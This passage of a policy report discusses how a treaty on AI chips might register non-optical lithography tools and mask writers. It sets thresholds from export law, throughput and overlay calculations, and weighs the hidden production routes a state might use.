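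Even so, the margins are looser than those for printing whole layers, and a chipmaker that already had immersion scanners could save several masks and exposures per layer. This is probably how electron beams would contribute to advanced chips in the next few years, if they do at all. The fab would still depend on its scanners, so a registry that covered scanners would already include the site.

### What volume is possible

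A rough estimate uses the same assumptions as for the slow Russian EUV machine: the tool runs half the time and writes 15 critical layers on each wafer, scanners pattern the rest, and 12 of the 60 large processors on a wafer work. A single 100 nA beam that takes 59 hours a layer would finish about five wafers a year, or 60 working processors, and fewer at the doses and currents that 15 nm lines need. That is enough to test a design, and chip designers use electron beams for this.

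A multi-beam tool that wrote one wafer layer an hour would support about 290 wafers a year, or 3,500 processors. If it wrote only the cuts on five layers at the same speed, it would support about 10,500 processors a year. Both figures assume an overlay accuracy that no multi-beam writer has publicly shown. Either total would be a very small addition to the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips.

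Maskless tools can easily make small batches of chips for military use, because many weapons use older and smaller chips. An overlay of 15 nm should be good enough for a 90 nm process. If such a chip measured 1 cm² and needed ten written layers, the one-layer-an-hour tool could pattern about 440 wafers a year, with some 600 chips on each. Even if half the chips failed, about 130,000 would work, and no masks would have to be ordered. AI accelerators, by contrast, are close to the worst case for these tools, because they combine large areas, very fine features and large production runs.

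A machine that met MAPPER's original target of ten wafers an hour, with the resolution and overlay for advanced layers, would support about 35,000 working processors a year on the same assumptions as before. But it would have to work at 15 nm rather than 45 nm, where the pattern contains nine times as many points and, by the shot-noise calculation, needs nine times the dose. With MAPPER's planned current, the higher dose alone would cut the machine's speed to less than two wafers an hour.

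## At what throughput and overlay should non-optical tools be registered?

Export law already classifies lithography tools by measured performance, so a treaty could start from its thresholds. Most of them cover resolution and overlay, and very few cover throughput. An AI treaty would also need a throughput threshold, because throughput is the main difference between a laboratory's electron-beam tool and one that could make accelerators in quantity.

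### The limits in export law

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the American rules, covers every scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm. Scanners at 193 nm and above have to meet two conditions. They must resolve features of 45 nm or less, and their "dedicated chuck overlay" must be 1.50 nm or less. This is the overlay error when one machine prints both layers with the wafer on the same table. A second tier covers the same machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. The Netherlands uses identical figures in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024).

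The limits for other tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than 40 states, including Russia, agree on export lists by consensus. The United States copied the Wassenaar wording into its earlier entry, which Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A* reproduces. Members updated the lists in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The table gives the values from before that update.

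| Tool | United States | Netherlands | Wassenaar, before the 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner below 193 nm | All | Under the EU list | All |
| Scanner at 193 nm or above | Features ≤45 nm (K = 0.25) and overlay ≤1.50 nm; second tier up to 2.40 nm | Same as US | Features ≤45 nm (K = 0.35), no overlay test |
| Imprint tool | Features ≤45 nm; separate entries for overlay below 1.5 nm and from 1.5 to 4.0 nm | Under the EU list | Features ≤45 nm |
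| Direct-write electron beam | Beam ≤15 nm or overlay <27 nm | Under the EU list | Same as US |
| Mask-making tool | Spot <65 nm and placement error <17 nm, or second-layer overlay <23 nm | Under the EU list | Same as US |

Japan joined the United States and the Netherlands in an informal agreement in January 2023. It has since widened its own controls on equipment for immersion lithography, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

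Whether the 45 nm limit covers a scanner depends on K, the k1 factor in the resolution formula. With K at 0.35, an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 has a legal resolution of 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm, so the limit doesn't cover it. With K at 0.25, the same machine has a resolution of 36 nm and is covered. At this lower value, the limit covers any 193 nm machine with an aperture of at least 1.07. No dry lens can reach that, so for 193 nm machines the American and Dutch limit in effect separates immersion scanners from dry ones.

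The overlay limits separate immersion scanners that have the same aperture and resolution. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists an overlay of 1.6 nm, just outside the first tier, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists 2.5 nm, just outside the second. However, *EUV Lithography System* (2015), a launch notice for the NXT:1980Di, gives its overlay as 1.2 nm, which would put it in the first tier. The 1.6 nm figure covers the whole wafer, and the earlier one may leave out the edge. A treaty with such tight limits would have to specify the overlay test in detail.

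### What the limits were meant to catch

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the American controls of October 2022 targeted logic chips of the 16-nanometre class and better. An American commission on AI had concluded in 2021 that blocking such chips required controlling EUV and immersion scanners. In 2024 the Dutch minister extended licensing to scanners with an overlay of 1.50 to 2.40 nm because they could also help make advanced chips for military use. She expected nine licence applications at first and then five a year.

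The direct-write and mask-making limits have a different history. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* traces equipment controls from the Cold War to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which took them over in 1996. An arms-control list has good reason to include a slow laboratory tool, since even a small batch of chips can matter in a weapon, but a treaty on AI accelerators deals with much larger numbers of chips.

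The American list does have a lithography entry about speed, which covers equipment that raises a controlled scanner's hourly output by more than 1 per cent. The closest equivalent for electron beams is a control on resists that need a dose of 1 microcoulomb (µC) per cm² or less. At that dose, the layer calculated earlier to take a single beam 59 hours would take 35 minutes. But a 15 nm square would receive only about 14 electrons, far too few to print lines reliably.

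Wassenaar also shows how limits can go out of date. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) explains that Russia has repeatedly vetoed new entries. The European Union responded in 2025 with a "500 series" for items that lack multilateral agreement, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*. A treaty should therefore let a technical committee adjust the thresholds by majority vote, so that one member cannot freeze them while the tools improve.

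### From accelerators to tools

A treaty threshold could start from the number of chips a hidden production line might make. Suppose the treaty aims to detect any route to 100,000 accelerators a year. That is about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and an eighth of the 800,000 accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, a figure cited by the American Enterprise Institute.

Assume that each accelerator uses one large processor, that each wafer yields 30 good ones, and that each wafer has 20 critical layers. The state then needs about 3,300 wafers, or 67,000 wafer layers. If a tool runs 8,000 hours a year:

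tools needed = wafer layers a year / (layers an hour × 8,000)

A single-beam tool that takes 59 hours per layer finishes about 136 layers a year, so the job would need about 490 such tools. At one layer an hour, it would need just over eight. One imprint tool patterning 80 wafers an hour could do the job in a tenth of its working year. These figures assume that each tool runs 8,000 hours a year, with less than 10 per cent downtime. That is optimistic for any of these tools, but the treaty needs an upper limit on what they could produce.

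For comparison, an immersion scanner might need 35 exposures to pattern the critical layers on each wafer. This fits the American Enterprise Institute's estimate that a 7-nanometre chip has about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each. At an effective 50 exposures an hour, a poor rate for a scanner, the job would take about 2,300 hours, or just over a quarter of a year. At the 275 an hour that ASML specifies for the NXT:1980Di, it would take 18 days.

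All these figures exclude the less demanding layers. The American Enterprise Institute puts the total for a 7-nanometre chip at more than 80 lithography steps, so a hidden line would probably need some older scanners too. The figures would double if each accelerator contained two large processors.

### How yield and overlay change the result

Poor yield proportionally increases the number of tools needed for a given output. The American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's "five-nanometre" process. At that yield, a wafer with room for 60 processors produces 12 good ones.

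| Good processors per wafer | Wafer layers needed | Single-beam tools | Tools at one layer an hour | Imprint tools at 80 an hour | Scanners at 50 exposures an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67,000 | 490 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 167,000 | 1,230 | 21 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 667,000 | 4,900 | 83 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

One imprint tool or three slow scanners would be enough even at three good processors per wafer, so low yield alone is a weak reason to leave a fast tool off the registry.

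Overlay has a much more abrupt effect. Suppose each critical layer must land within 5 nm of its target in both directions, a third of the width of a 15 nm wire. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, with three standard deviations equal to the tool's overlay. A processor with 20 critical layers has to pass 40 such tests:

share of processors that pass = (chance that one error is within 5 nm)^40

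The last column of the next table starts from 30 good processors per wafer before any overlay losses.

| Overlay | Share that pass | Tools needed at one layer an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 99% | 8.4 |
| 5 nm | 90% | 9.3 |
| 6 nm | 61% | 14 |
| 7.5 nm | 16% | 54 |
| 10 nm | 0.3% | 2,600 |
| 15 nm | 0.00002% | 36 million |

Yield collapses as overlay error rises from about 6 to 10 nm. At 10 nm, a fab would need roughly ten wafers for each working processor. Thirty-two fast imprint tools could in theory still make 100,000 processors a year, but they would use about a million wafers.

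The collapse would come at a different overlay if the tolerance changed. With a tolerance of 10 nm, every overlay figure in the table would double, and a tool with an overlay of 15 nm would still produce 16 per cent. The calculation overstates output in one respect, because it gives each processor a single error per layer and direction, while real errors vary across the chip. It also understates output, because some chips outside the tolerance would still work, only less well. Raaijmakers quotes ASML's Bart Paarhuis, who explains that misaligned features have less contact area and so more electrical resistance, which makes the chip slower and less efficient.

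### Resolution alone

The simplest rule would register every tool that can print features of 45 nm or less. It would miss none of the tools that matter, and owners would find it hard to hide fine resolution for long. But it would also cover almost every research electron-beam writer, including those that would take months to write one full wafer. The American entry for imprint tools is also too broad, since it explicitly includes hot embossing and micro contact printing tools, which laboratories use for many things besides chips.

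Multibeam's MBX writes 30 nm features when they are isolated but only 50 nm features when they are dense, so it could fall on either side of a resolution threshold. A treaty should use the 30 nm figure, because a fab could print lines with a scanner and then use the MBX to make isolated cuts in them.

The American list has another way to leave out laboratory equipment. One entry for other chipmaking tools covers only those designed for volume production, for example because they accept standard carriers for wafers of 200 mm or more. This test would work badly for electron-beam tools, which can be slow enough to load by hand. If a tool takes 59 hours a layer, a technician has to load a wafer only once every two and a half days.

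### Resolution with overlay

Adding the scanner overlay limit of 2.40 nm would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the tools a treaty should cover. Canon's imprint tool, which has a specified overlay of 4 nm, would not have to be registered, even though the calculation above suggests that 99 per cent of processors would survive such an overlay. The American entry for imprint tools covers overlays up to and including 4.0 nm, so it includes Canon's tool but would miss one specified at 4.1 nm.

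A treaty needs a looser limit, partly because owners can make overlay look worse in a test and engineers can improve it later. The existing direct-write limit of 27 nm would also work for imprint. A tool at 27 nm would have to improve more than threefold before even 16 per cent of processors passed at a 5 nm tolerance. An owner would have to make a 4 nm tool perform almost seven times worse to get it off the registry. This limit would mainly exclude coarse equipment such as Prinano's PL-AS, whose alignment precision is below 100 nm, unless tests showed that it could do much better.

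### A throughput floor

Throughput alone is a poor test because it can rank a less capable machine higher. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*, a dry scanner, patterns more than 300 wafers an hour, while its *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, a more capable immersion scanner, patterns 295. But among tools that already meet the resolution and overlay limits, a throughput floor would separate potential production tools from laboratory ones.

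Electron-beam throughput depends so heavily on the pattern that the treaty would have to define a standard layer. It could use the earlier example, a 300 mm wafer with 30 per cent of its area written at 100 µC/cm². Writing one such layer an hour takes a total beam current of 5.9 microamperes. Inspectors could then apply the floor to current, which is easier to measure than the speed of a whole production run. They would also avoid being misled by figures such as Multibeam's 25 wafers an hour, which is for writing identification codes.

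A floor of one standard layer an hour would be too high, because ten unregistered tools at 0.9 layers an hour could pattern enough wafers for the 100,000 accelerators. MAPPER's 2017 machine, which took about 85 minutes per wafer, might also have escaped registration. At a floor of 0.1 layers an hour, a state would need about 84 tools just under the floor to pattern the same number of wafers. That floor corresponds to a current of about 590 nanoamperes (nA), well above the 100 nA of the single-beam example. An 18-beam tool with 100 nA in each beam would be at about three times the floor.

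A state could partly get around the floor by using a more sensitive resist. At 30 µC/cm², a tool just under 590 nA would write a layer in about three hours instead of ten, and about 25 such tools would be enough. The lines would be less even, but the state might accept that.

### A site total

To cover large numbers of slow tools, the treaty could set a limit on the total number of standard layers that all the fine-patterning non-optical tools at a site could write in a year, including tools below the individual floor. If the total passed 6,700 layers, enough for about 10,000 accelerators, the owner would have to register every such tool there. Forty-nine single-beam tools at 100 nA would come just under this limit, and a university with five would reach about a tenth of it.

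A state could still spread 490 tools over ten or more sites. It would then need either the rest of a production line at each site or regular shipments of unfinished wafers between sites, and both would be hard to conceal. Counting the national total of tools would also help. The owner might also divide one factory into several "sites" on paper, so the treaty should treat buildings that exchange unfinished wafers as one site.

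The rule's weakness is that someone has to count the small tools. A yearly declaration of the number of tools and their maximum currents, checked by occasional visits, might be enough.

### Combining the limits

The limits work better together. The treaty could require a non-optical tool to be registered if it can print features of 45 nm or less, has an overlay of 27 nm or better, and can write at least 0.1 standard layers an hour. The site total would apply to tools that miss only the throughput limit. If an owner doesn't disclose a figure, the tool should count as meeting that limit until inspectors measure the figure. The next table applies the individual and combined limits to tools discussed earlier, using the makers' figures where they exist.

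| Tool | 45 nm resolution alone | Resolution and 2.40 nm overlay | One layer an hour alone | Combined limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBPG 5200, single beam | Yes | No | No | Only through the site total, if below 590 nA |
| Xizhi | Yes | Not known | Not known | Yes, until measured |
| MAPPER FLX-1200 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Multibeam MBX | Yes, on isolated features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
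| Prinano PL-SR | Yes | Not known | Not known | Yes, until measured |

These limits are illustrative. They are based on detecting production of 100,000 accelerators a year, and that figure is a political choice. If governments wanted to detect 10,000 a year instead, the site total would have to be a tenth as large, and a university with several electron-beam tools might come close to it.

### Later upgrades

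The combined limits would fail if an owner could leave a tool unregistered and then upgrade it. American law tries to prevent this by controlling upgrade equipment as well as whole machines. Its top-tier entry covers products that both improve an immersion scanner's resolution and bring its overlay to 1.5 nm or less. Read literally, the entry excludes products that improve only overlay, although most upgrades would target overlay. A treaty should require a report when any one registered property improves.

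The treaty could require owners of unregistered tools to report any change that takes a tool past half of a registration limit. Inspectors would then learn of an electron-beam tool at 295 nA, before it reached the 590 nA limit. Owners of Canon's imprint tools would have to report every station they added, since each one adds about 25 wafers an hour.

Some tools have more capability than their software lets the owner use. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) covers this case for frequency changers, which control motor speed and can drive uranium centrifuges. It exempts a device whose hardware or software keeps it below the limit, but only if removing the restriction requires the original manufacturer, or software or keys described in separate entries. This makes sense for exports, because the manufacturer is in another country and the authorities can refuse to release the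 key.

Counting only the beams that a tool's software switches on would make much less sense for a tool that a state has built for itself, because the government could order the manufacturer to unlock the rest. If such a tool has 18 electron beams of 100 nA each and its software switches on only two, the registry should count all 18. The counted current would then be 1,800 nA instead of 200 nA, and the owner would have to register the tool.

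## Should mask writers and research electron-beam systems be registered?

The thresholds above apply to tools that pattern wafers. A mask writer normally doesn't handle wafers, but it makes the masks that scanners need and the templates that nanoimprint tools need. Registering mask writers might therefore help control both kinds of tool, though a fab needs a writer for only some hours per mask and can then use the mask for years.

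### How masks and templates are made

A mask for a deep-ultraviolet scanner starts as a fused-silica plate, 152 mm square, with a thin film that blocks light. The mask maker coats the plate with resist, writes the pattern into the resist, develops it and etches the film through the gaps. An EUV mask is a mirror of about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, with the pattern in an absorbing film on top. Both kinds need careful inspection and often repair, because the scanner would print a flaw in the mask on every patch of the wafer it exposes.

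The scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold, so lines 38 nm wide on the wafer are 152 nm wide on the mask. A laser can draw lines that wide, and mask makers use laser writers for many of their less demanding masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Photomask Japan 2025* (2025) describes a study by DNP and the laser-writer maker Mycronic, which found that masks from a laser writer and an electron-beam writer performed very similarly. This result probably holds only for fairly coarse patterns. Masks for fine layers also carry narrow bars that are too thin to print but sharpen the image of the lines beside them, and on an EUV mask even the main lines can be only 60 nm wide. Both need an electron beam, as do imprint templates.

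### Single-beam and multi-beam writers

The older kind of electron-beam mask writer, made by JEOL and NuFlare of Japan, shapes one beam into a small rectangle or triangle and exposes the pattern shape by shape. More complicated patterns take longer, and by 2016 the slowest masks took more than 30 hours to write.

A multi-beam writer passes electrons through a plate with hundreds of thousands of holes, which divide them into separate beams, and an electrode beside each hole switches its beam on or off. The beams sweep the whole mask whatever the pattern, so every pattern takes the same time to write, according to the trade magazine AEI. Only NuFlare and the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication are known to sell such machines. IMS's product page lists 262,144 beams and less than ten hours per mask for its first commercial model, the MBMW-101. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge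 Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that the latest IMS design has 590,000 beams and writes masks for "2-nanometre" chips more than ten times as fast as a single shaped beam.

NuFlare's MBM-3000, from 2023, has 500,000 beams and a writing time of ten hours, according to the conference report *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023). Kawaguchi, Kojima and Saito report that tests at several customers' sites confirmed the machine's gains in accuracy and speed. Its successor, the MBM-4000, places features to within 1.1 nm, according to *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (Washinmura, 2026). Most of these figures come from the makers. At the 2023 conference, Samsung's Sang-Hee Lee said writing an EUV mask takes 14 to 18 hours.

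Few multi-beam mask writers exist. IMS had 50 in the field in June 2023, according to Peters and Stolberg, and MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030* puts its market share at more than 75 per cent. JEOL, which builds the platform for IMS's writers, took 14 orders in 2020 and expected 18 the next year. At that rate, about 16 a year, IMS would have added enough since mid-2023 to have a little over 100 in the field now, and the world total would be about 140. That may be too high, because JEOL described demand as slow to recover in its annual report of June 2026, although 88 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, expected purchases to rise over three years.

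Prices for multi-beam writers do not appear to be public. MarketPublishers' *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market Growth 2026-2032* gives an average price of about $7 million for all electron-beam writers, including laboratory systems, so a multi-beam writer probably costs several times as much. According to its annual report, NuFlare sold 52.5 billion yen (about $475 million) of mask writers in the year to March 2019, and two customers accounted for half of its total sales.

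### China's mask writers

No Chinese company has publicly confirmed that it makes a production mask writer. Most of the evidence of a programme comes from an internet forum. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, the user tokenanalyst interprets a Chinese patent as a design for a multi-beam mask writer. The patent's number marks it as a utility model, which China grants without a full examination, and the patent doesn't show that anyone has built the machine.

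Chinese mask makers are also some way behind. According to another post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, which summarises their 2025 results, Longtu Photomask mass-produces masks for 90-nanometre chips and is validating them for 65-nanometre ones, while Qingyi Optoelectronics works on processes down to 40 nanometres. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips, so it must have a better source of masks, most likely its own imported mask writers or a foreign supplier. Imports are plausible because NuFlare reported in 2019 that Chinese investment in mask making was accelerating and that it planned to sell more in China.

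Vendors in Japan would have records of those imported writers. JEOL lists a Shanghai subsidiary that services its industrial equipment, so its records on machines in China may be fairly current.

### What registering mask writers would achieve

Registration would cost little because there are so few makers and machines. It would also help inspectors look for EUV programmes. *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) reports that 95 per cent of respondents agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. The eBeam Initiative promotes electron-beam technology, but current practice supports the respondents' view. On a panel reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key*, Glen Scheid said there was "no doubt" that mask makers use multi-beam writers for EUV masks.

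A multi-beam writer in a country with no declared EUV scanner would be worth asking about, though it might have an innocent use. Tekscend Photomask (2024) describes Europe's first multi-beam writer, installed in Dresden, as suitable for advanced optical masks as well as EUV ones. A more serious problem is that a fab with immersion scanners doesn't need a multi-beam writer. A single shaped beam can write its masks, though slowly, so a registry of multi-beam writers alone would miss the method SMIC uses today.

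The vendor records would be unusually independent. IMS keeps its files in Austria, although Intel (2023) said it would remain the majority owner after selling about 10 per cent of the company to TSMC.

### Why the number of writers says little about chip output

Unlike the number of scanners, the number of mask writers does not limit how many chips a state can make. A writer that takes ten hours per mask and runs 8,000 hours a year makes 800 masks. In the earlier immersion scanner example, the critical layers of one chip needed 35 exposures. If each exposure needs its own mask, one writer could supply the critical-layer masks for about 22 chip designs a year.

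Each mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. The hidden production line in the previous section needed 3,300 wafers a year to make 100,000 accelerators, so one set of masks would last about 30 years.

A state could also buy its masks abroad or make them before the treaty took effect. Eighty masks, roughly enough for every layer of a 7-nanometre chip, weigh about 26 kg without their cases. A state relying on stockpiled masks could not change the chip's design without making new ones. Because designs improve every year or two, the old masks would gradually lose value, but chips made with them would still work.

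Many mask writers have nothing to do with advanced chips. Tekscend Photomask recently added a laser writer in Europe, partly to replace tools at the end of their lives. Registering every such machine would take inspectors' time and reveal little about AI accelerators.

### Research systems

Universities and institutes use electron-beam systems from makers such as Raith in Germany and JEOL and Elionix in Japan, mostly for quantum devices, photonics and new materials. Estimates of how many exist are very rough. MarketPublishers puts world production of electron-beam writers, including mask writers, at about 248 in 2025. If 200 of those were research systems or similar tools, and each lasts 15 years, there would be about 3,000 at that rate. Production was probably lower in earlier years, so 1,500 to 3,000 seems reasonable. The estimate relies on one seller of market reports and leaves out electron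 microscopes that laboratories have converted.

Research tools as a whole are even more numerous. Heidelberg Instruments, a German maker of laser writers and other fine-patterning tools, says in *Beta site installation of NanoFrazor with parallelization capabilities at EPFL* that it has installed more than 1,500 systems in over 50 countries. Most laser writers are too coarse to meet the 45 nm limit. The NanoFrazor, which patterns with a heated needle, is fine enough but extremely slow.

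Some "research" systems are now used in factories. According to a 2026 JEOL seminar notice, customers use the company's electron-beam writers to make sensors for cars and lasers for 5G base stations. JEOL expects more demand from makers of the lasers that carry data between machines in AI data centres. These factories would still have to register if only universities were exempt, but not if the exemption applied to a tool model. Sorting tools by capability avoids this problem.

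Full registration would require 8,000 inspector-days a year if two inspectors spent two days on each of 2,000 systems. That is more than 40 times the earlier estimate for quarterly visits to eight fabs. Universities could bear the cost. If each system lost two days of tool time at $1,500 a day and required five days of staff time at $500 a day, registration would cost its owner $5,500 a year, or $11 million worldwide. A yearly declaration that took half a day to prepare would cost about $250 per system.

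### Could a laboratory make the masks?

An electron-beam machine such as China's Xizhi is probably too slow to pattern advanced wafers in quantity, but speed matters much less for masks because each one only has to be written once.

A full mask pattern covers 104 by 132 mm. If the beam exposes 30 per cent of that area at 100 microcoulombs (µC) per cm², it must deliver about 4,100 µC. A fine beam of 10 nanoamperes (nA) would take 4.8 days to do this, so 35 masks would take about 24 weeks. An imprint master has finer features but covers only 26 by 33 mm. At the dose calculated earlier for 15 nm features, a 1 nA beam would write it in eight and a half days.

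A beam that drifted during those days would put features in the wrong place, but the scanner would shrink the errors fourfold. As a rough guide, the EBPG 5200, the older single-beam tool discussed earlier, has an overlay error of ±12 nm. On a mask, an error of that size would become 3 nm on the wafer, in addition to the scanner's own overlay error. That would be poor for an advanced chip, but some chips might still work. An imprint tool doesn't shrink the pattern, so the full 12 nm would remain. A laboratory tool is therefore a more believable source of scanner masks than of imprint templates, provided its stage can hold a mask plate.

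### How the IAEA treated small holders of nuclear material

The IAEA faced a similar choice in nuclear safeguards, between thorough checks and a light burden on states with little to inspect. From 1974, a state with little or no nuclear material, and none in a nuclear facility, could sign a small quantities protocol. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) explains that the protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures for as long as the state met those conditions.

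The exemption also left the agency unable to check whether a state still qualified for it. The agency could not require or verify an initial report of the state's nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association. A state planning a nuclear facility had to notify the agency only six months before bringing in material, rather than supply the design when it decided to build. In 2005, 76 states had such protocols in force, and the agency's board agreed that the protocols were a weakness in the system (IAEA 2005).

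The board considered phasing the protocols out but chose to revise them. States that had or planned a nuclear facility could no longer use one. The others had to file a first report and supply early design information, and the agency regained its right to inspect. Those states' duties stayed light because the new text lets a state combine its reports on material into one annual report.

The revision replaced a protocol already in force only if the state concerned agreed. Saudi Arabia kept the old version until the end of 2024, while it was building its first research reactor. A lithography treaty should therefore include the first report and the right to visit from the beginning.

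### Exemption, declaration or registration

| Rule for research systems | Work for owners | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | None | Masks and templates from laboratories, and later upgrades |
| Yearly national declaration | About half a day per system | Undeclared systems, and changes during the year |
| Registration above a technical line | Visits and tests for tools above the line | Slower or less accurate tools that can still write some masks |

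A registration threshold based on beam current would work badly for mask writing. The MBMW-101, at up to 1,000 nA, exceeds the 590 nA threshold suggested for direct-write tools, but a 10 nA laboratory beam falls well below it and could also write masks. The threshold could also cover tools whose beams are too wide for fine lines at high current. This may be true of an electron-beam system listed by the trade fair Surface Technology Germany, which reaches 800 nA and can expose a whole 300 mm wafer. Inspectors should measure current at a setting that still prints 45 nm features.

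Placement accuracy is a better test for mask writers. A limit of 5 nm across a full mask plate, which becomes 1.25 nm on the wafer, should cover the best production writers and leave out most laboratory systems. The 17 nm figure in export law would cover many more tools. Inspectors would have to measure accuracy themselves by writing a grid on a plate and checking it with a separate instrument. An owner could still make the result look worse to avoid registration.

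The evidence favours full registration for writers that meet the 5 nm limit, alongside the direct-write tools covered by the earlier thresholds. States would list all other electron-beam systems that can write features of 45 nm or less in a yearly national declaration. They would file a complete first list, report planned upgrades in advance, accept occasional visits and declare any full-size mask or template that a laboratory writes.

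Registration would be weakest against a laboratory system that a state never declares. *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (Chen, 2025) describes Xizhi as a large machine resembling a cabinet, so a similar one could fit in an ordinary research building that inspectors wouldn't know to visit. It might write the critical masks for one chip in about half a year. The state would still need a scanner to use the masks, so missing one writer would do much less harm than missing one scanner.

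## Could a state build an unregistered route to advanced chips?

A country could probably run a small hidden line for advanced chips if it had its own scanners, experienced engineers and a large legal chip industry to hide them in. China comes closest to meeting those conditions. Hiding a line that makes millions of processors a year would be much harder, mainly because a fab needs so much besides its lithography tools.

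### Four routes compared

A state could try to avoid the registry by leaving some domestic scanners undeclared or assembling machines from salvaged parts. It could also imprint the critical layers with its own templates, or write them with many electron-beam tools.

The table gives a rough yearly output for each route, assuming the tools run half the time and older scanners pattern the easier layers. Each wafer has 20 critical layers, which take 35 exposures on a scanner, and room for 60 large processors. Twelve of the 60 work, except in the imprint row, which uses Canon's defect rate.

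| Route | Hidden tools | Processors a year | Main obstacle | Most likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared domestic scanners | Two, at 50 exposures an hour | About 150,000 | Overlay, which no outsider has measured | Coating tracks and laser chambers that no declared fab can account for |
| Machines from salvaged parts | One, at 50 exposures an hour | About 75,000 | Few donor machines, and difficult realignment | An imported scanner that its owner can't produce |
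| Imprint with own templates | One cluster, at 80 layers an hour | About 7,000, or far more with small chips | Defects and worn templates | Template copying and fine mask writing |
| Many electron-beam tools | 100 single-beam tools | About 4,500 | Speed | The purchase and staffing of so many tools |

Undeclared scanners would produce the most chips, and they would be easiest to hide if the state set them aside before inspectors made the first inventory. But they might not print working chips. Forecasts put commercial 7-nanometre production on Chinese scanners in the 2030s, though a government that accepted poor yields could start earlier.

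Salvaging an imported lens could be the quickest route, because the lens is already known to work. Baker considers that a state might divert chipmaking machines from a site where it was supposed to destroy them. For chips, Baker suggests storing them for a long time before destroying them, so that they are obsolete by the time anyone could take them. ASML's 2015 immersion scanner is still good enough for 7-nanometre production, so storage wouldn't help much with scanners, and inspectors would have to watch the lens being broken.

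Defects would cut imprint's output of usable large chips far below what its speed suggests. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre on each of 20 layers, only 0.7 per cent of chips the size of NVIDIA's A100 would escape random defects. A far larger share of small chips would escape them. The cluster would make about 350,000 imprints a year and use up between 175 and 7,000 templates, depending on which estimate of template life is right. Inspectors who found that many used templates would recognise them as evidence of imprint production.

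A hundred single-beam tools would make fewer than 1 per cent as many processors as Huawei is expected to be able to make in 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts that capacity at 750,000 chips. Ten multi-beam tools writing one layer an hour could make about 26,000, but no one has publicly demonstrated such a tool with the overlay accuracy needed.

All of these routes are slow if the state also has to build a fab. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that even the established industry needs years to add capacity. A state could save time by hiding the production line inside an existing plant.

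### What a hidden line needs besides lithography

An advanced line needs machines to etch, deposit, clean and measure, along with the chemicals they consume. The supplier shares below are approximate.

| Input | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes | Could inspectors watch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coating tracks | Tokyo Electron, about 90 per cent | Kingsemi, weaker on immersion | Yes, while fabs import them |
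| Advanced resist | Five Japanese companies, about 90 per cent | A few per cent of ArF resist | Partly, because volumes are small |
| Etching and deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | AMEC and NAURA, strong in many steps | Poorly |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA, more than half | Weak for advanced chips | Fairly well |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT is developing it | Yes, while production is concentrated |
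| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Several companies offer similar methods | Poorly |

The track, which coats and develops the wafers, is probably the most useful item on this list. A production fab normally joins one track to each scanner, so the number of tracks limits how many scanners a state can run at full speed. If a fab paired a Chinese scanner with a Japanese track, Tokyo Electron would have sales and service records for the track, just as a foreign supplier would for an imported laser.

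Track records would expose hidden scanners much better than they would expose the other tools, because Canon's imprint tool applies its own resist and a slow electron-beam tool can work with a simple laboratory coater. Even hidden scanners could escape the check, since a fab can move an old track from a retired scanner, and Kingsemi, based in Shenyang, already sells tracks for the less demanding layers.

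Resist is harder to track. The two undeclared scanners in the first table would make about 440,000 exposures a year. At roughly two millilitres per coating, they would need less than 900 litres of resist a year, which would fit in a van. But most resists keep for only six months to a year or so, so a state can't stockpile enough for a decade. It would have to keep buying from Japan, divert resist from declared fabs or rely on a domestic product that may print less evenly.

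Memory could be a tighter limit than either. An A100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are piles of memory chips placed beside the processor. At that rate, 150,000 processors would need 750,000 stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of this memory, so diversion at that scale would be hard to overlook. The state could use ordinary memory instead, but the processors would spend more time waiting for data.

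China's domestic supply of chipmaking tools is improving fastest in etching and deposition. American Affairs, a policy journal, forecast that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably run with half its tools made in China. Buying the other half would still leave records abroad. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes that a fab also needs experienced staff, because much of the skill of running one comes only from years of practice. A hidden line would probably need several hundred such people, and their absence would be noticed at the fabs they left.

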